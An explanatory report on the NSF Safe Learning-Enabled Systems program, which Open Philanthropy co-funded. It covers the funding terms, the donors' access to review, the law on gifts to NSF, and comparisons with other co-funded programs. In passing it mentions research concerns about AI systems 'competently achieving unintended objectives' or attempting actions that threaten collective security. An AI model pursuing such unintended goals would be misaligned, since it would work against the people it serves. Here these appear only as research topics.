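# The NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program as a case of philanthropic co-funding of federal AI safety research

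## The program, its funders and the terms between them

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) was a US National Science Foundation (NSF) grant program that funded research, mostly at universities, on the safety of systems that use machine learning. NSF opened it in February 2023 with a planned budget of $20 million over two years. Private donors contributed $5 million of that on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that considers advanced AI a possible cause of global catastrophe.

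In co-funding, a public agency and a private donor both pay for one research program. NSF would like more of it, and in September 2025 its leaders met senior figures from 27 philanthropic organizations to look for opportunities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Building Collaborations* (2026). The SLES donor already had firm priorities on the program's subject, so it matters a good deal which decisions the donor made and which NSF made.

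### The agency and the donors

Congress created NSF in 1950 as an independent federal agency. It funds basic research outside medicine and runs no laboratories of its own. NSF provides about one-fourth of federal support for basic research at academic institutions, according to *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the document that opened the program. The agency receives about 55,000 proposals a year and funds about 11,000 of them.

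That document is a solicitation, a published call for proposals in which NSF sets a program's scope, eligibility, review and award rules. Proposals then go through merit review. A program officer (a scientist, engineer or educator working at NSF) reads each one and usually picks three to ten outside experts to read it too. They judge its potential to advance knowledge ("intellectual merit") and to benefit society ("broader impacts"), and apply any criteria specific to the program. The program officer weighs the experts' reviews, which are only advisory, and recommends an award or a refusal to a division director. For an award, a grants officer commits the money after a financial and policy check.

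Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, studies where donations might do the most good and recommends grants accordingly. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. NSF named both organizations as partners in SLES. Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to seek the most good per dollar or hour. Some of them prioritize catastrophic risk from AI.

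Open Philanthropy had already funded researchers doing such work without going through NSF. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records that in April 2022 it recommended about $14.5 million for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That was nearly three times what it later gave to SLES.

### Dates and money

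Dan Hendrycks, who announced the program online to AI safety researchers under the name Dan H, said it took a year to negotiate. Hendrycks is executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and he had ties to both sides. The World Economic Forum's profile *Dan Hendrycks* credits an NSF graduate fellowship and an Open Philanthropy fellowship with supporting his research. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* lists a grant of $1,433,000 to his organization in February 2023, the month SLES opened. He was therefore well placed to hear how the talks had gone, but he was not a disinterested source. His account puts the start of the talks in early 2022, well before the release of ChatGPT that November made AI safety a common topic in Washington.

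NSF posted the solicitation, NSF 23-562, on February 27, 2023, with both donors' logos at the top. It held a webinar for applicants on April 5 and set proposal deadlines of May 26, 2023 and January 16, 2024. Open Philanthropy's $5 million grant to NSF is dated April 2023, some weeks after the solicitation came out, so the parties had settled the published terms before the formal date of the gift. Open Philanthropy says that NSF "will regrant the funds" to research projects. The donors therefore gave their money to NSF, which has statutory power to accept gifts, and NSF made the awards to the winning universities.

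NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. Applicants could ask for one of two sizes:

| Project class | Budget | Longest duration | Awards per deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | up to $800,000 | three years | up to 5 |
| Synergy | $800,001 to $1,500,000 | four years | up to 4 |

If every winner asked for the maximum, a round would cost $10 million, with five awards of $0.8 million and four of $1.5 million. The private $5 million would cover half of one round, or a quarter of the planned total, which is one private dollar for every three public ones. NSF did not break the $20 million down by source in the solicitation, but Hendrycks thanked Open Philanthropy for funding a portion of the call, which fits a gift inside the total better than one on top of it. The private share of actual spending could differ a little from the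 plan, since NSF put the first round of awards at $10.9 million.

There is no sign that more private money followed. Open Philanthropy lists a single sum on its page for the grant, and NSF has since archived the program. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited researchers to apply directly to the funder, in research areas it had chosen. Narayanan (2025), in *request-for-proposals-technical-ai-safety-research*, a notice to an Auburn University mailing list, quoted the call's planned size as roughly $40 million over five months. That is about eight times the gift to NSF and twice the planned budget of SLES from all sources. NSF now has a public partner for AI Forge, a later program to make AI more reliable in high-stakes settings, which it runs jointly with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

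### What counted as safety

NSF defines a learning-enabled system as one with machine-learning components embedded in it. A self-driving car is one example. NSF also included "foundational" systems that others apply in many domains, a description that fits the large language models behind chatbots.

The technical case for the program began with how developers normally test a model. They score it on a fixed set of examples, and a good score gives only limited assurance about conditions outside that set. NSF conceded that proving a model safe on every possible input may be impossible, so it asked for guarantees that hold across systematically generated data from realistic but suitably pessimistic operating conditions. It also wanted better ways to monitor systems after deployment and, in some cases, to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic to find faults that external testing would miss.

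NSF was concerned about silent failures as well as crashes and wrong predictions. A system might report unjustified confidence on data unlike anything in its training, or it might go wrong by "competently achieving unintended objectives". Many people who study risk from advanced AI worry most about this second failure, in which a machine works very well toward the wrong end. The phrase appears only in the solicitation's introduction. When NSF later listed notions of safety, it used engineering terms: robustness, reliability under uncertainty and human error, resilience to rare extreme events, and safe behavior in unfamiliar domains. It left the list open, so a proposal on unintended objectives could qualify, but its author would have had to express the idea in terms that could pass the next test.

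That test was the safety plan. NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one of four sections:

- **Components:** the parts of the system that learn, and why they suit it.
- **Rationale:** a plain-language account of what end-to-end safety means for this system, whether in precise mathematical terms or as something to establish empirically, and why it is critical.
- **Safety Plan:** the assumptions about the environment under which the system is safe, and an automated, semi-automated or interactive technique for establishing how far it has the safety properties.
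- **Validation:** a plan for checking the technique through simulation, prototyping and integration with real systems. Synergy projects had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

The "end-to-end" requirement is demanding because it covers the whole system. For a delivery robot, researchers would have to make a claim about the whole machine, such as a bound on how often it bumps into someone, and state the lighting, floor and crowd conditions under which the bound holds. Showing that the camera software recognizes people 99% of the time would not be enough. The requirement is natural for a robot but much harder to meet for a chatbot, because there is no agreed list of harmful outcomes to bound.

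NSF excluded work that applied existing machine-learning methods without addressing safety characteristics such as robustness or uncertainty. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, including the study of inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model. The researchers may not have found it natural to separate security from safety. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on an NSF workshop that Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania organized for SLES grantees and others. One of the workshop's four working groups covered attacks and defenses.

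The program also excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. Hendrycks took this to rule out research with high "capabilities externalities", meaning safety work that also makes AI systems more powerful. But as worded, the exclusion applied only to projects whose safety benefit came mainly from better standard performance. A project with a separate safety benefit, such as a tool for seeing how a model works, would still have been eligible even if it also made models more capable.

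### Who held which power

NSF kept every decision about individual proposals. It agreed to manage the peer review and make the awards, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures would "only observe the review process". The donors could see proposals and review information, including panel summaries and reviews without the reviewers' names. NSF would also give them information from grantees' annual and final reports.

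The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing letters of support. This rule closed the most direct way for a funder to steer public money to its own staff. It did not apply to people whom Open Philanthropy only funded, so an academic with an existing grant from the donor could apply like anyone else.

Grantees had to acknowledge the donors as well as NSF in their publications and reports. NSF's model sentence credits "funds provided to the National Science Foundation by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures". The donors supplied a quarter of the money, but the sentence applies to every award, whether or not private dollars reached that project. The credit also outlasts the program. An award for work on small autonomous vehicles runs until July 2027, and its abstract on GrantEngine, a site that republishes federal grant data, credits the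 partnership with Open Philanthropy.

On paper this is a strict separation, and there is no evidence that anyone breached it. But the access NSF described covers rejected proposals as well as winning ones, so the donors could learn which research groups wanted to work on AI safety, what they proposed and what expert reviewers thought of it. That information is useful to an organization that makes its own grants in the same field. The solicitation has no rule on what the donors might do with it, though a separate agreement may have had one. Leaving names off the written reviews also protects reviewers less if a donor's representative is listening to the panel discussion.

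### Choosing projects and setting the topic

These rules all govern the choice among proposals. The parties settled the program's subject and exclusions before NSF published the solicitation, in which NSF did not state who had proposed what. Setting the scope may well be the greater power, because an exclusion rules out every proposal of its kind, including those that nobody then writes, while a hostile reviewer can block a single proposal. A donor satisfied with the scope would therefore give up rather little by staying out of the selection.

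Some of the evidence suggests that the donors' side helped shape it. NSF wrote that the program "builds on the joint goals" of all three organizations, and Open Philanthropy filed the gift under its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. The exclusion of safety gained through standard performance also closely resembles a policy described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research*, which is not to pursue research that makes a model safer by improving its general capabilities. But the resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because the idea circulated widely among AI safety researchers, and Hendrycks did not say who took part in the year of negotiation.

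NSF's account of the program is different. *Science of Safe AI* describes the "catalyst" for SLES as the need for safe operation in autonomous systems for control and robotics, and mentions the donors only as partners. Michael Littman, then director of one of the three NSF divisions behind the program, presented it to Federal News Network as the unsolved engineering problem of building software that is safe at first deployment and stays safe as it adapts to new data. The outlet likened this to the safety principles behind bridges and airplanes. Neither account mentions catastrophic risk. The program's demand for precise specifications and rigorous evidence fits this engineering view, since engineers already think about aircraft and industrial control in those terms.

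Yet the engineering language did not necessarily come from NSF. Open Philanthropy also recommended $309,441 to the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for research on machine learning in safety-critical environments, and filed the grant under the same focus area. It evidently saw such work as relevant to its own concerns.

Most likely, the offer of money helped put the subject on NSF's agenda, and NSF staff then gave it much of its technical form. The evidence that the money had this effect comes largely from Hendrycks, who wrote that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential to creating the program. If so, the gift had high additionality, meaning that it caused research that would not otherwise have been funded. However, he wrote this while thanking a funder of his own organization, and NSF has published no comparable account of what it would have done without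 the gift. Even without his account, and whoever drafted each clause, the donors had some influence over the topic, because Open Philanthropy gave its $5 million for this program by name and NSF could not spend it on another branch of computer science.

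## The law and budget of private gifts to NSF

Open Philanthropy named SLES as the purpose of its $5 million. That may not have legally required NSF to spend the money on the program, because Congress lets the agency accept private money only from donors who attach almost no conditions.

### What the statute allows

Paragraph (f) of 42 U.S.C. § 1870, *General authority of Foundation*, begins by giving NSF the authority "to receive and use funds donated by others". An agency that could receive gifts but not use them would have to wait for Congress to release the money.

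Donors must give "without restriction", but Congress allowed one exception: they may require NSF to use the money "in furtherance of one or more of the general purposes of the Foundation". The paragraph does not list these purposes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, NSF's founding act sets very broad aims: scientific progress, the country's health, wealth and well-being, and its defense. Almost any research would fit these aims, so the permitted restriction does little more than keep gifts within NSF's mission.

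In 2007 Congress added an exception to paragraph (f) that lets donors give money for specific prize competitions in "basic research", as the White House budget office defines that term. Congress last amended section 1870 in 2022 and did not change paragraph (f). The ban on conditions covers only money. Paragraph (e), which allows NSF to acquire land, equipment and other property by gift, has no such ban.

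### An unconditional gift for a named program

NSF tells people who donate through its website that it considers their money an "unconditional gift". NSF's *Notes to the Financial Statements* for fiscal 2024 restates the statutory condition for donations in general, including those from foundations, and adds that the money is available "as necessary to support NSF programs". Yet Open Philanthropy describes its $5 million as support for one named program. Neither NSF nor the donors appear to have published a gift agreement or memorandum for SLES, so any attempt to reconcile these descriptions has to rely on the statute and NSF's practice.

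Two points count against treating a named program as a choice of "one or more" of NSF's general purposes. A $20 million grant competition is very specific for a general purpose. And if donors could already name a program, Congress would have had little reason to add the 2007 exception that lets them name a prize competition, unless it only wanted to remove doubt. The reading is still possible, because research on AI safety does promote the progress of science and the phrase "one or more" seems to leave donors some choice.

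It seems more likely that the donors expressed a preference that NSF had already decided to follow. By the date of the grant, NSF had published the solicitation and told applicants how much it planned to spend, so the donors could be confident about where their money would go without imposing a formal condition. If this is right, NSF was legally free to spend the $5 million on other research, but its public commitment and the risk of losing the trust of these and other donors held it to SLES.

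NSF might also have taken the money under some other authority. It keeps restricted contributions from foreign governments in a deposit fund at the Treasury, ties each one to a particular awardee and does not count the money as its own. However, NSF describes this arrangement only for foreign governments. The acknowledgment that NSF drafted for SLES grantees, which mentions funds provided "to the National Science Foundation", fits an ordinary donation better.

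NSF's lawyers publicly discussed the general problem at a 2015 workshop on partnerships with private foundations. MSRI's *Partnerships*, an account of the workshop by a mathematics institute in Berkeley, quotes Sandra Scholar, an assistant general counsel at NSF. Scholar explained that private organizations can do anything the law does not forbid, while NSF can do only what falls within the powers and mission Congress gave it. A planned program therefore "may not work with our statutory funding", but the lawyers could "often find a path forward" if partners came early. Scholar's description of that path does not settle the SLES case.

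However, the Gates Foundation had already committed $24 million to a named NSF program on agriculture, announced in 2009. An NSF official first had to write the foundation a grant proposal, and the legal steps for accepting the money took about six months. NSF's lawyers evidently accepted that arrangement under the same wording of paragraph (f), so they are unlikely to have thought SLES unlawful.

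NSF's inspector general does not appear to have published a review of how the agency handles gifts. The *FY 2025 Financial Statement Audit Transmittal and At A Glance* (2025) reports that Kearney, the outside auditor, found no reportable noncompliance with laws or grant agreements. This is mildly reassuring, but an audit of a $9 billion agency's accounts is unlikely to examine the terms of one gift from two years earlier.

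### From the donor to a university

NSF accepts gifts at its discretion, based partly on "public policy considerations", and generally declines them from anyone who does business with the agency or wants to. This is presumably to avoid the impression that a donation buys a contract or a grant. Open Philanthropy was not competing for NSF's money. Academics it funded could compete for it, but the published rule does not cover such indirect interests.

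Once NSF accepts a gift, the money moves in four steps:

1. The donor pays NSF, which books the gift as revenue when the money arrives.
2. The money enters the Donations account, a trust fund in the federal budget that holds private gifts to NSF. It becomes available without a new vote in Congress, and NSF has no deadline for spending it.
3. NSF makes a grant to a university. This creates an obligation, meaning a binding promise to pay.
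4. The university draws on the grant over several years as the work proceeds, and the Treasury records each payment as an outlay.

The SLES gift can no longer be traced at the third step. GrantEngine's copy of the abstract for the small-vehicle project does not give the donated share of the award, and the public accounts show only totals for all gifts. The U.S. Treasury's *Appropriations, Outlays, and Balances* gives the receipts, payments and balance for fiscal 2023, and its later edition gives them for fiscal 2025. NSF's *FY 2025 Budget Request to Congress* and the White House budget for fiscal 2027 give the sums committed to awards.

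| Donations account, in millions of dollars | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 27.7 | 26.3 |
| Committed to awards | 24.4 | 25 |
| Paid out | 5.7 | 16.0 |
| Balance at year end | 63.1 | 89.4 |

The balance has grown mainly because universities spend slowly. At the end of fiscal 2025, NSF had already promised grantees about $64 million of the $89.4 million balance.

Open Philanthropy's grant date of April 2023 falls in fiscal 2023, which ended that September, but neither side has published the payment date, and the donors may have paid in installments. For comparison, $5 million equals 18% of all the gifts NSF received in fiscal 2023 and 19% of those in fiscal 2025, so the gift was large for this account. It equals about 0.05% of the roughly $9.4 billion in NSF's regular accounts for fiscal 2023, and all of that year's gifts together equal 0.3%.

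The official forecasts for the account are not very informative. The White House expects $40 million in gifts in each of fiscal 2026 and 2027, but NSF had also forecast $40 million for fiscal 2025 and received about a third less.

### What a memorandum commits

NSF usually sets out a partnership in a memorandum before any money is transferred. Its current template, the *Memorandum of Intent* (2026), dates from three years after SLES opened, so the terms for SLES may have been different.

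In the template memorandum, NSF and the donor declare a shared interest and list areas where they might cooperate, such as joint funding calls. They agree to take unresolved disputes to senior officials, and either can leave with 90 days' notice. The memorandum is "not legally enforceable" and obliges neither side to provide funds, so if a donor withdrew before paying or NSF decided not to spend its planned share, the other side could not use the memorandum to compel it.

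The rules on confidentiality are firmer. A partner's staff who see proposals or other non-public information must meet the same conflict-of-interest standards as NSF's staff and reviewers, and NSF expects them to sign the same form. A similar rule for SLES would have limited what the donors' observers could do with the reviews they saw. NSF also cautions partners that it may have to release their information under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). A FOIA request may be the best way to find out how NSF's lawyers treated the SLES gift.

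According to NSF, a second document, the partnership management plan, records the two sides' roles, the resources they will share, the timeline, and how closely the partner wants to be involved with proposals and grantees. An equivalent plan for SLES would reveal much more than the memorandum about who controlled what.

### NSF's search for partners

NSF now openly seeks donors. It lists the "opportunity to create NSF programs aligned with shared priorities" as a benefit of partnership, and says that it and its partners "co-develop the program focus". A donor can therefore expect to help choose a program's subject under present policy, whereas the donors' part in choosing the subject of SLES has to be inferred from fragmentary evidence. NSF presumably sees no conflict with the ban on restricted gifts, because the partners agree on a program and NSF then runs it.

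The September 2025 summit was part of this effort. The Federation of American Scientists, which hosted it, counted 32 leaders from philanthropy and 16 NSF representatives. Most of the 27 philanthropic organizations had little or no experience with federal agencies, and they asked for basic guidance on which legal structures were possible and how money could flow. One of the main shared interests was AI, including tools for evaluating AI systems and frameworks for assuring their quality.

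Some participants had run into the problem of restricted gifts, or a similar one. They recommended fiscal sponsorship when a foundation's way of giving does not fit federal funding rules. The foundation pays an intermediary organization, which supports work aligned with NSF's, while the foundation keeps its own reporting terms and expected outcomes. This gives a donor firmer control than a gift to NSF but adds a layer of administration.

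Speed is another concern. Participants said that memoranda took months, whereas NSF says that partners can generally sign one based on its template in under a month. Even if NSF is right, the partners still have to design the program, which is harder than agreeing on a memorandum.

### Budget cuts and additionality

Foundation boards can be hesitant to join programs whose federal funding might disappear, according to the Federation of American Scientists' account of the summit. Their concern is reasonable, because the White House's fiscal 2027 budget request proposed cutting NSF's computer science directorate, which ran SLES, from about $1,004 million to $346 million. NSF's regular appropriations would fall from about $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, excluding a separate $900 million proposed for research facilities. Even if donors gave the full $40 million in the forecast and NSF put all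 of it into computer science, it would replace only about 6% of the directorate's loss.

A budget request is only a proposal, and the year before, Congress rejected a plan to cut NSF by more than half, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. But even the prospect of cuts makes additionality harder to measure.

For a single topic, additionality is what the agency and the donor spend together, minus what the agency would have spent alone. SLES had a planned budget of $20 million, including the $5 million gift. If NSF would otherwise have spent nothing on AI safety research, as Hendrycks's account suggests, the gift led to $20 million of it, three-quarters paid for with public money that NSF could have spent on other science. If NSF would have run a $15 million program by itself, the gift added $5 million. If NSF would have spent the full $20 million anyway, the gift added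 nothing to AI safety funding and freed $5 million for other uses.

No record shows what an agency would have spent without a gift. For an established program, the usual substitute is the previous year's spending, which works tolerably well when budgets are steady but badly when they are cut deeply. Suppose NSF has been spending $10 million a year on a topic when Congress cuts the directorate by the proportion in the 2027 request. A donor offers $5 million, NSF puts in $2 million, and the program survives at $7 million. If NSF would otherwise have closed the program, the gift added $7 million. If NSF would have cut every topic equally, it would have kept about $3.4 million for this one, so the gift added only $3.6 million and the other $1.4 million replaced public money. The published accounts would be identical in both cases. They would also show total spending on the topic down by $3 million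 from the year before, so even a gift that added $7 million could look like a failure.

The baseline can shift without any cut in total spending. In fiscal 2025 NSF committed about $8.17 billion, roughly the same as in 2024, but it funded only about 8,800 new research projects, down from 11,000. These figures come from Briefly's summary of an analysis by the journal *Science*, in which an unnamed NSF employee attributed the drop partly to preparations for the proposed cuts. A program that a donor supported that year could have kept the same budget while funding a fifth fewer projects.

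NSF's performance targets do not distinguish gifts that pay for new research from gifts that replace public spending. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* makes partnerships an agency-wide strategy and separates performance goals, which have measurable targets, from indicators, which only give context. In the copy of NSF's strategic plan on StratML, the number of new partners is an indicator, while the money "leveraged from industry, nonprofit and federal partners" is a performance goal. This goal gives NSF staff a reason to bring in outside money, and both kinds of gift would count toward it equally.

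## Other public research programs with private co-funders

NSF worked with private partners before SLES and has done so since. Its 2009 program with the Gates Foundation, Basic Research to Enable Agricultural Development (BREAD), funded science that might help small farmers in poor countries. From 2019, NSF ran Fairness in Artificial Intelligence with Amazon. ReDDDoT, a 2024 program on the responsible design of technology, had five philanthropic partners, including the Ford Foundation. In December 2025, NSF opened CAMEL, a program on school mathematics, with the Walton Family Foundation and other philanthropies.

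The closest later case in AI safety is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, launched in July 2025 with money from governments, charities and AI companies.

| Program | Who set the topic | Who chose the projects | How the money moved | What the donor received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLES | NSF and donors, in unknown proportions | NSF, with donors observing | Gift to NSF, which made the awards | Proposals, reviews, report information, credit |
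| BREAD | NSF, around a Gates priority | NSF | Through NSF; Gates money paid for partners abroad | Research on its own cause |
| Fairness in AI | NSF and Amazon | NSF, with Amazon shut out of review | Separate NSF and Amazon awards | Statistics, its own reports, a license to inventions |
| CAMEL | NSF, under an agreement with donors | NSF; Walton may observe | NSF makes all the awards | Top-rated proposals, reports, credit |
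| Alignment Project | UK AISI | Expert panel; funders may also score | Pooled fund, with some contributions reserved | A possible say in selection |

### Whose topic it was

The donor's priority is easiest to see in BREAD. In the first solicitation, *Basic Research to Enable Agricultural Development*, NSF placed the program within its existing work on plant genomes but required every proposal to show its relevance to smallholder farming in the developing world, which it called a major distinction from its other programs. BREAD was part of a $1.2 billion Gates Foundation initiative for smallholder farmers, according to Davis, who covered the launch for the news site SciDev.Net. NSF kept to its own mission by refusing purely applied work that would only deliver current technology. So the donor supplied the problem and NSF decided what kind of science to fund, which seems to be roughly what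 happened with SLES. But BREAD applicants had to address the donor's cause, whereas SLES applicants could ignore catastrophic risk.

The fairness program had more mixed origins. *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that NSF made 21 exploratory grants on AI and society from 2018, so Amazon did not have to interest the agency in the subject. But the solicitation also reflects Amazon's interests. In it, NSF wrote that the funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems", which is a commercial goal as well as a public one, though research might equally show that people should reject a system.

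UK AISI took the lead in choosing what the Alignment Project would study. It published its own list of research areas and said it had deliberately favored those it thought AI safety researchers underrate. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it also asked directly, as one of its priority questions, how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security even when the systems are attempting to take them. SLES applicants with the same concern had to express it as a safety property of a particular system.

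An agency can also choose the topic before looking for donors, as NSF did in 2026 with a program on scientific datasets for training AI. Boston University's *NSF Launches the AI Enabled Scientific Discovery Program* (2026) reports that NSF is open to philanthropic and private partners who would "expand support" for the program. A donor who joins at that stage can make the program larger but has little chance to change its subject.

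AI Forge, NSF's joint program with DARPA, has no philanthropic partner in a role like Open Philanthropy's. DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) justifies the program's research challenges by arguing that private industry underfunds them because they lack immediate commercial payoff. The 15 challenges cover interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, according to *AI Forge Research Forum*, GovSignals' enrollment page for universities. SLES, by contrast, excluded research on defending systems against adversaries. A military co-funder evidently brings its own priorities, and AI Forge openly presents them as national security.

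DARPA's official announcement, *AI Forge*, describes a forum of frontier AI companies, universities and government that will "fund, guide, and manage" university-led projects. The companies seem to be contributing mainly computing power, models and expertise, and it is unclear whether they will also contribute money. If they help guide the research, they will have more say over it than the SLES donors had after NSF published the solicitation.

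### Who chose the projects

NSF made the final decisions in all four of its programs in the table, but its partners' access to the review process varied widely. In the BREAD solicitation, NSF gave the Gates Foundation no role in review. Amazon could neither observe review nor receive proposals, and NSF gave it only summary information such as the number of proposals and the distribution of reviewers' ratings. The SLES donors could observe review and see both successful and rejected proposals.

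The CAMEL rules fall in between and are far more detailed than those for SLES. NSF's *Collaboratory to Advance Mathematics Education and Learning for K-12* (2025) allows the Walton Family Foundation to observe review but not take part. Foundation staff must sign the same conflict-of-interest form as NSF's reviewers. After the review, NSF shares with the foundation only the proposals that reviewers rated "Competitive" or "Highly Competitive", along with unsigned reviews, and it tells reviewers beforehand that it may do so. The foundation may not pass the material to any outside organization. It has no right to approve grantees, and its staff may not join a proposal or write a letter supporting one.

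Unlike the published SLES rules, these terms keep rejected proposals from the donor and limit what it may do with the rest. They still have a smaller weakness, since foundation employees with a "need to know" may use the proposals, and these could include the people who make the foundation's own education grants. NSF also mentions "other philanthropic partners", who get no access to proposals, but it does not name them. Applicants therefore cannot tell from the solicitation, as they could with SLES, whose money they would be taking.

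UK AISI gives its funders more power over which projects are selected. The application guidance for its Alignment Project says that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and that the final decisions are based on the reviews. The funders at the time included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business. UK AISI received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Each shortlisted team spent about four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the revised proposal.

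OpenAI joined later. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can support. This is plausible, because experts had reviewed the applications before OpenAI announced its grant. But OpenAI's statement describes only one company's conduct in one round. The guidance would have let a funder behave differently, and nobody appears to have published the funders' scores.

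### How the money moved

BREAD's planned budget was $48 million over five years, half from NSF and half from the Gates Foundation. NSF's plant genome program paid only US institutions, so NSF's half went to American researchers and the Gates half paid for their partners abroad. The American scientists applied for the whole amount, and their university passed the foreign share on as a subaward. NSF also told applicants not to treat BREAD as a source of money for the kind of fundamental research that other NSF programs already supported.

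There was a strong case that the Gates money was additional, because it paid for work that NSF's usual rules excluded. In SLES, by contrast, private and public money paid for the same kind of research at the same kind of university, and NSF could legally have funded all of it.

NSF's fairness program with Amazon used parallel funding, in which an agency and a donor support the same projects through separate awards. The agency and donor usually choose the projects together, but Amazon left the choice to NSF. Applicants submitted one budget for the whole project, and the winners revised theirs after NSF and Amazon told them how the cost would be split. NSF then made a grant for its part, and Amazon paid its part through a contract or a gift. Each committed $10 million over three years, and the first round would use up to $7.6 million of the combined $20 million.

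Amazon's money never had to enter NSF's accounts, so the ban on conditional gifts to the agency presumably did not apply. This arrangement also made the public record less complete. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that the budgets in the agency's list of awards include only NSF's portion. Parallel funding also gave each research team a direct legal relationship with the company, whereas SLES grantees dealt only with NSF.

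The Alignment Project grew from £15 million at its launch to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth, which is a little less than the quarter of SLES funding that came from private sources. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, reports that Canada reserved its contribution of up to $1 million for Canadian research, and that Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. UK AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears after they report on milestones, which gives it much more control over them than NSF has over universities.

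The Alignment Project is not permanent, despite its large coalition. UK AISI first said that a second round would open in the summer. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it now considers a similar program in 2026 unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants. The fairness program ended after its three planned years. An NSF program director told Brookings that the agency was "not walking away" from the subject and would absorb it into its general computer science funding. Brookings noted that the work would then lack its own budget line, which makes it hard to check whether NSF kept its word.

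### Amazon and research on its own conduct

Amazon was selling the kind of system the fairness researchers would study. A study by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had found that Rekognition, Amazon's facial-recognition product, was worse than products from IBM and Microsoft at identifying the gender of women and people with darker skin. Amazon disputed the methods and said the researchers had not tested its newer version. Anyone who wanted federal money for similar work under the new program would also have to take money from Amazon.

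Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Nature* that organizations working to make AI fair must have public funding and peer review. AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) reported his criticism and printed NSF's reply. Nicholas Weber, who studied research funding at the University of Washington, objected that researchers who wanted to avoid a conflict of interest might not apply and would lose access to a federal program unusually well suited to their field (Government Technology, *Amazon’s Role in AI Fairness Research Raises Eyebrows*).

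Although Amazon was excluded from proposal review, it benefited from the program in other ways. It could require grantees to write reports in its own format, join calls and accept on-site reviews. One of the two annual grantee meetings took place at Amazon in Seattle. Grantees had to give NSF and Amazon a royalty-free license to any inventions. They also had to release their software under terms that let companies build it into closed products, and NSF ruled out the common open-source licenses that prevent this.

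NSF replied that Amazon had no role in selection, that the research would be open, and that the company's staff could advise a project only with the grantee's consent. Brookings also defended the arrangement as better than having companies fund academics directly, and none of the grantees it contacted had concerns about the selection process. Brookings disclosed that both NSF and Amazon were its donors.

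The reply is convincing about selection, since NSF kept Amazon further from the proposals than it later kept the SLES donors, and there is no evidence that the company influenced an award. But it does not resolve Weber's objection, because the people who stayed away would not be among the grantees Brookings contacted. It also does not address the pressure on those who took the money. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) points out that medicine and public health recognize deep conflicts of interest when companies fund evaluations of their own products, and applies that lesson to a leading conference on AI fairness.

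As a remedy, Weber proposed in VentureBeat's *Will Amazon’s cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research* that Amazon "just give money to the National Science Foundation". Open Philanthropy did roughly that four years later. This arrangement removed the separate contracts, but researchers who objected to the donor still had to either accept its money or stay out of the program.

### Two failures at the National Institutes of Health

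The clearest cautionary examples come from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. In 2012 the National Football League (NFL) pledged $30 million for research on brain injuries and other health problems. The money was to pass through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that Congress created to raise private funds for the agency. NIH later chose a study of about $16 million on how to detect a degenerative brain disease linked to repeated blows to the head. The league questioned the impartiality of the study's leader, Robert Stern of Boston University.

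Democratic staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee concluded in a 2016 report that the NFL had improperly tried to influence the choice of grantee. NIH kept Stern's team and paid for the study with its own money. The NFL rejected the report's conclusions.

Merit review therefore held, but the league's payment was not kept separate from its opinion of the winner. The league still controlled money it had promised, and the committee staff thought that the Foundation for the NIH had done too little to keep the league at a distance. SLES also protected merit review, since its donors had no vote. Those donors could threaten to withhold money only if they had not yet paid the full $5 million, and the solicitation did not specify when they would pay.

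In the second case, the officials were at fault. An NIH institute planned a $100 million trial of whether moderate drinking protects the heart, and alcohol companies pledged about two-thirds of the cost through the same foundation. NIH stopped the trial in June 2018, after a working group of the director's advisory committee found that institute staff had sought the industry's money in breach of NIH policy and had hidden their contacts with the companies from colleagues. Staff and outside scientists had discussed the trial with the companies before the grant competition, and one of those scientists then won the grant. The working group also thought the trial could show benefits while missing harms such as cancer.

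In the alcohol case, the rule against soliciting donors failed, and the competition was unfair as a result. The SLES solicitation had no equivalent rule. Its restrictions covered only proposals and their review, whereas the important contacts in the alcohol case took place before the call for proposals. SLES also had a long period of private negotiation. Nothing suggests that anyone hid it from NSF's leadership or used it to favor a particular applicant, and a competition with about nine awards a year is harder to tailor to one team than a single large trial. Still, publishing a record of the talks would be a better safeguard than relying on a lack of complaints.

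### Donors with a product and donors with a cause

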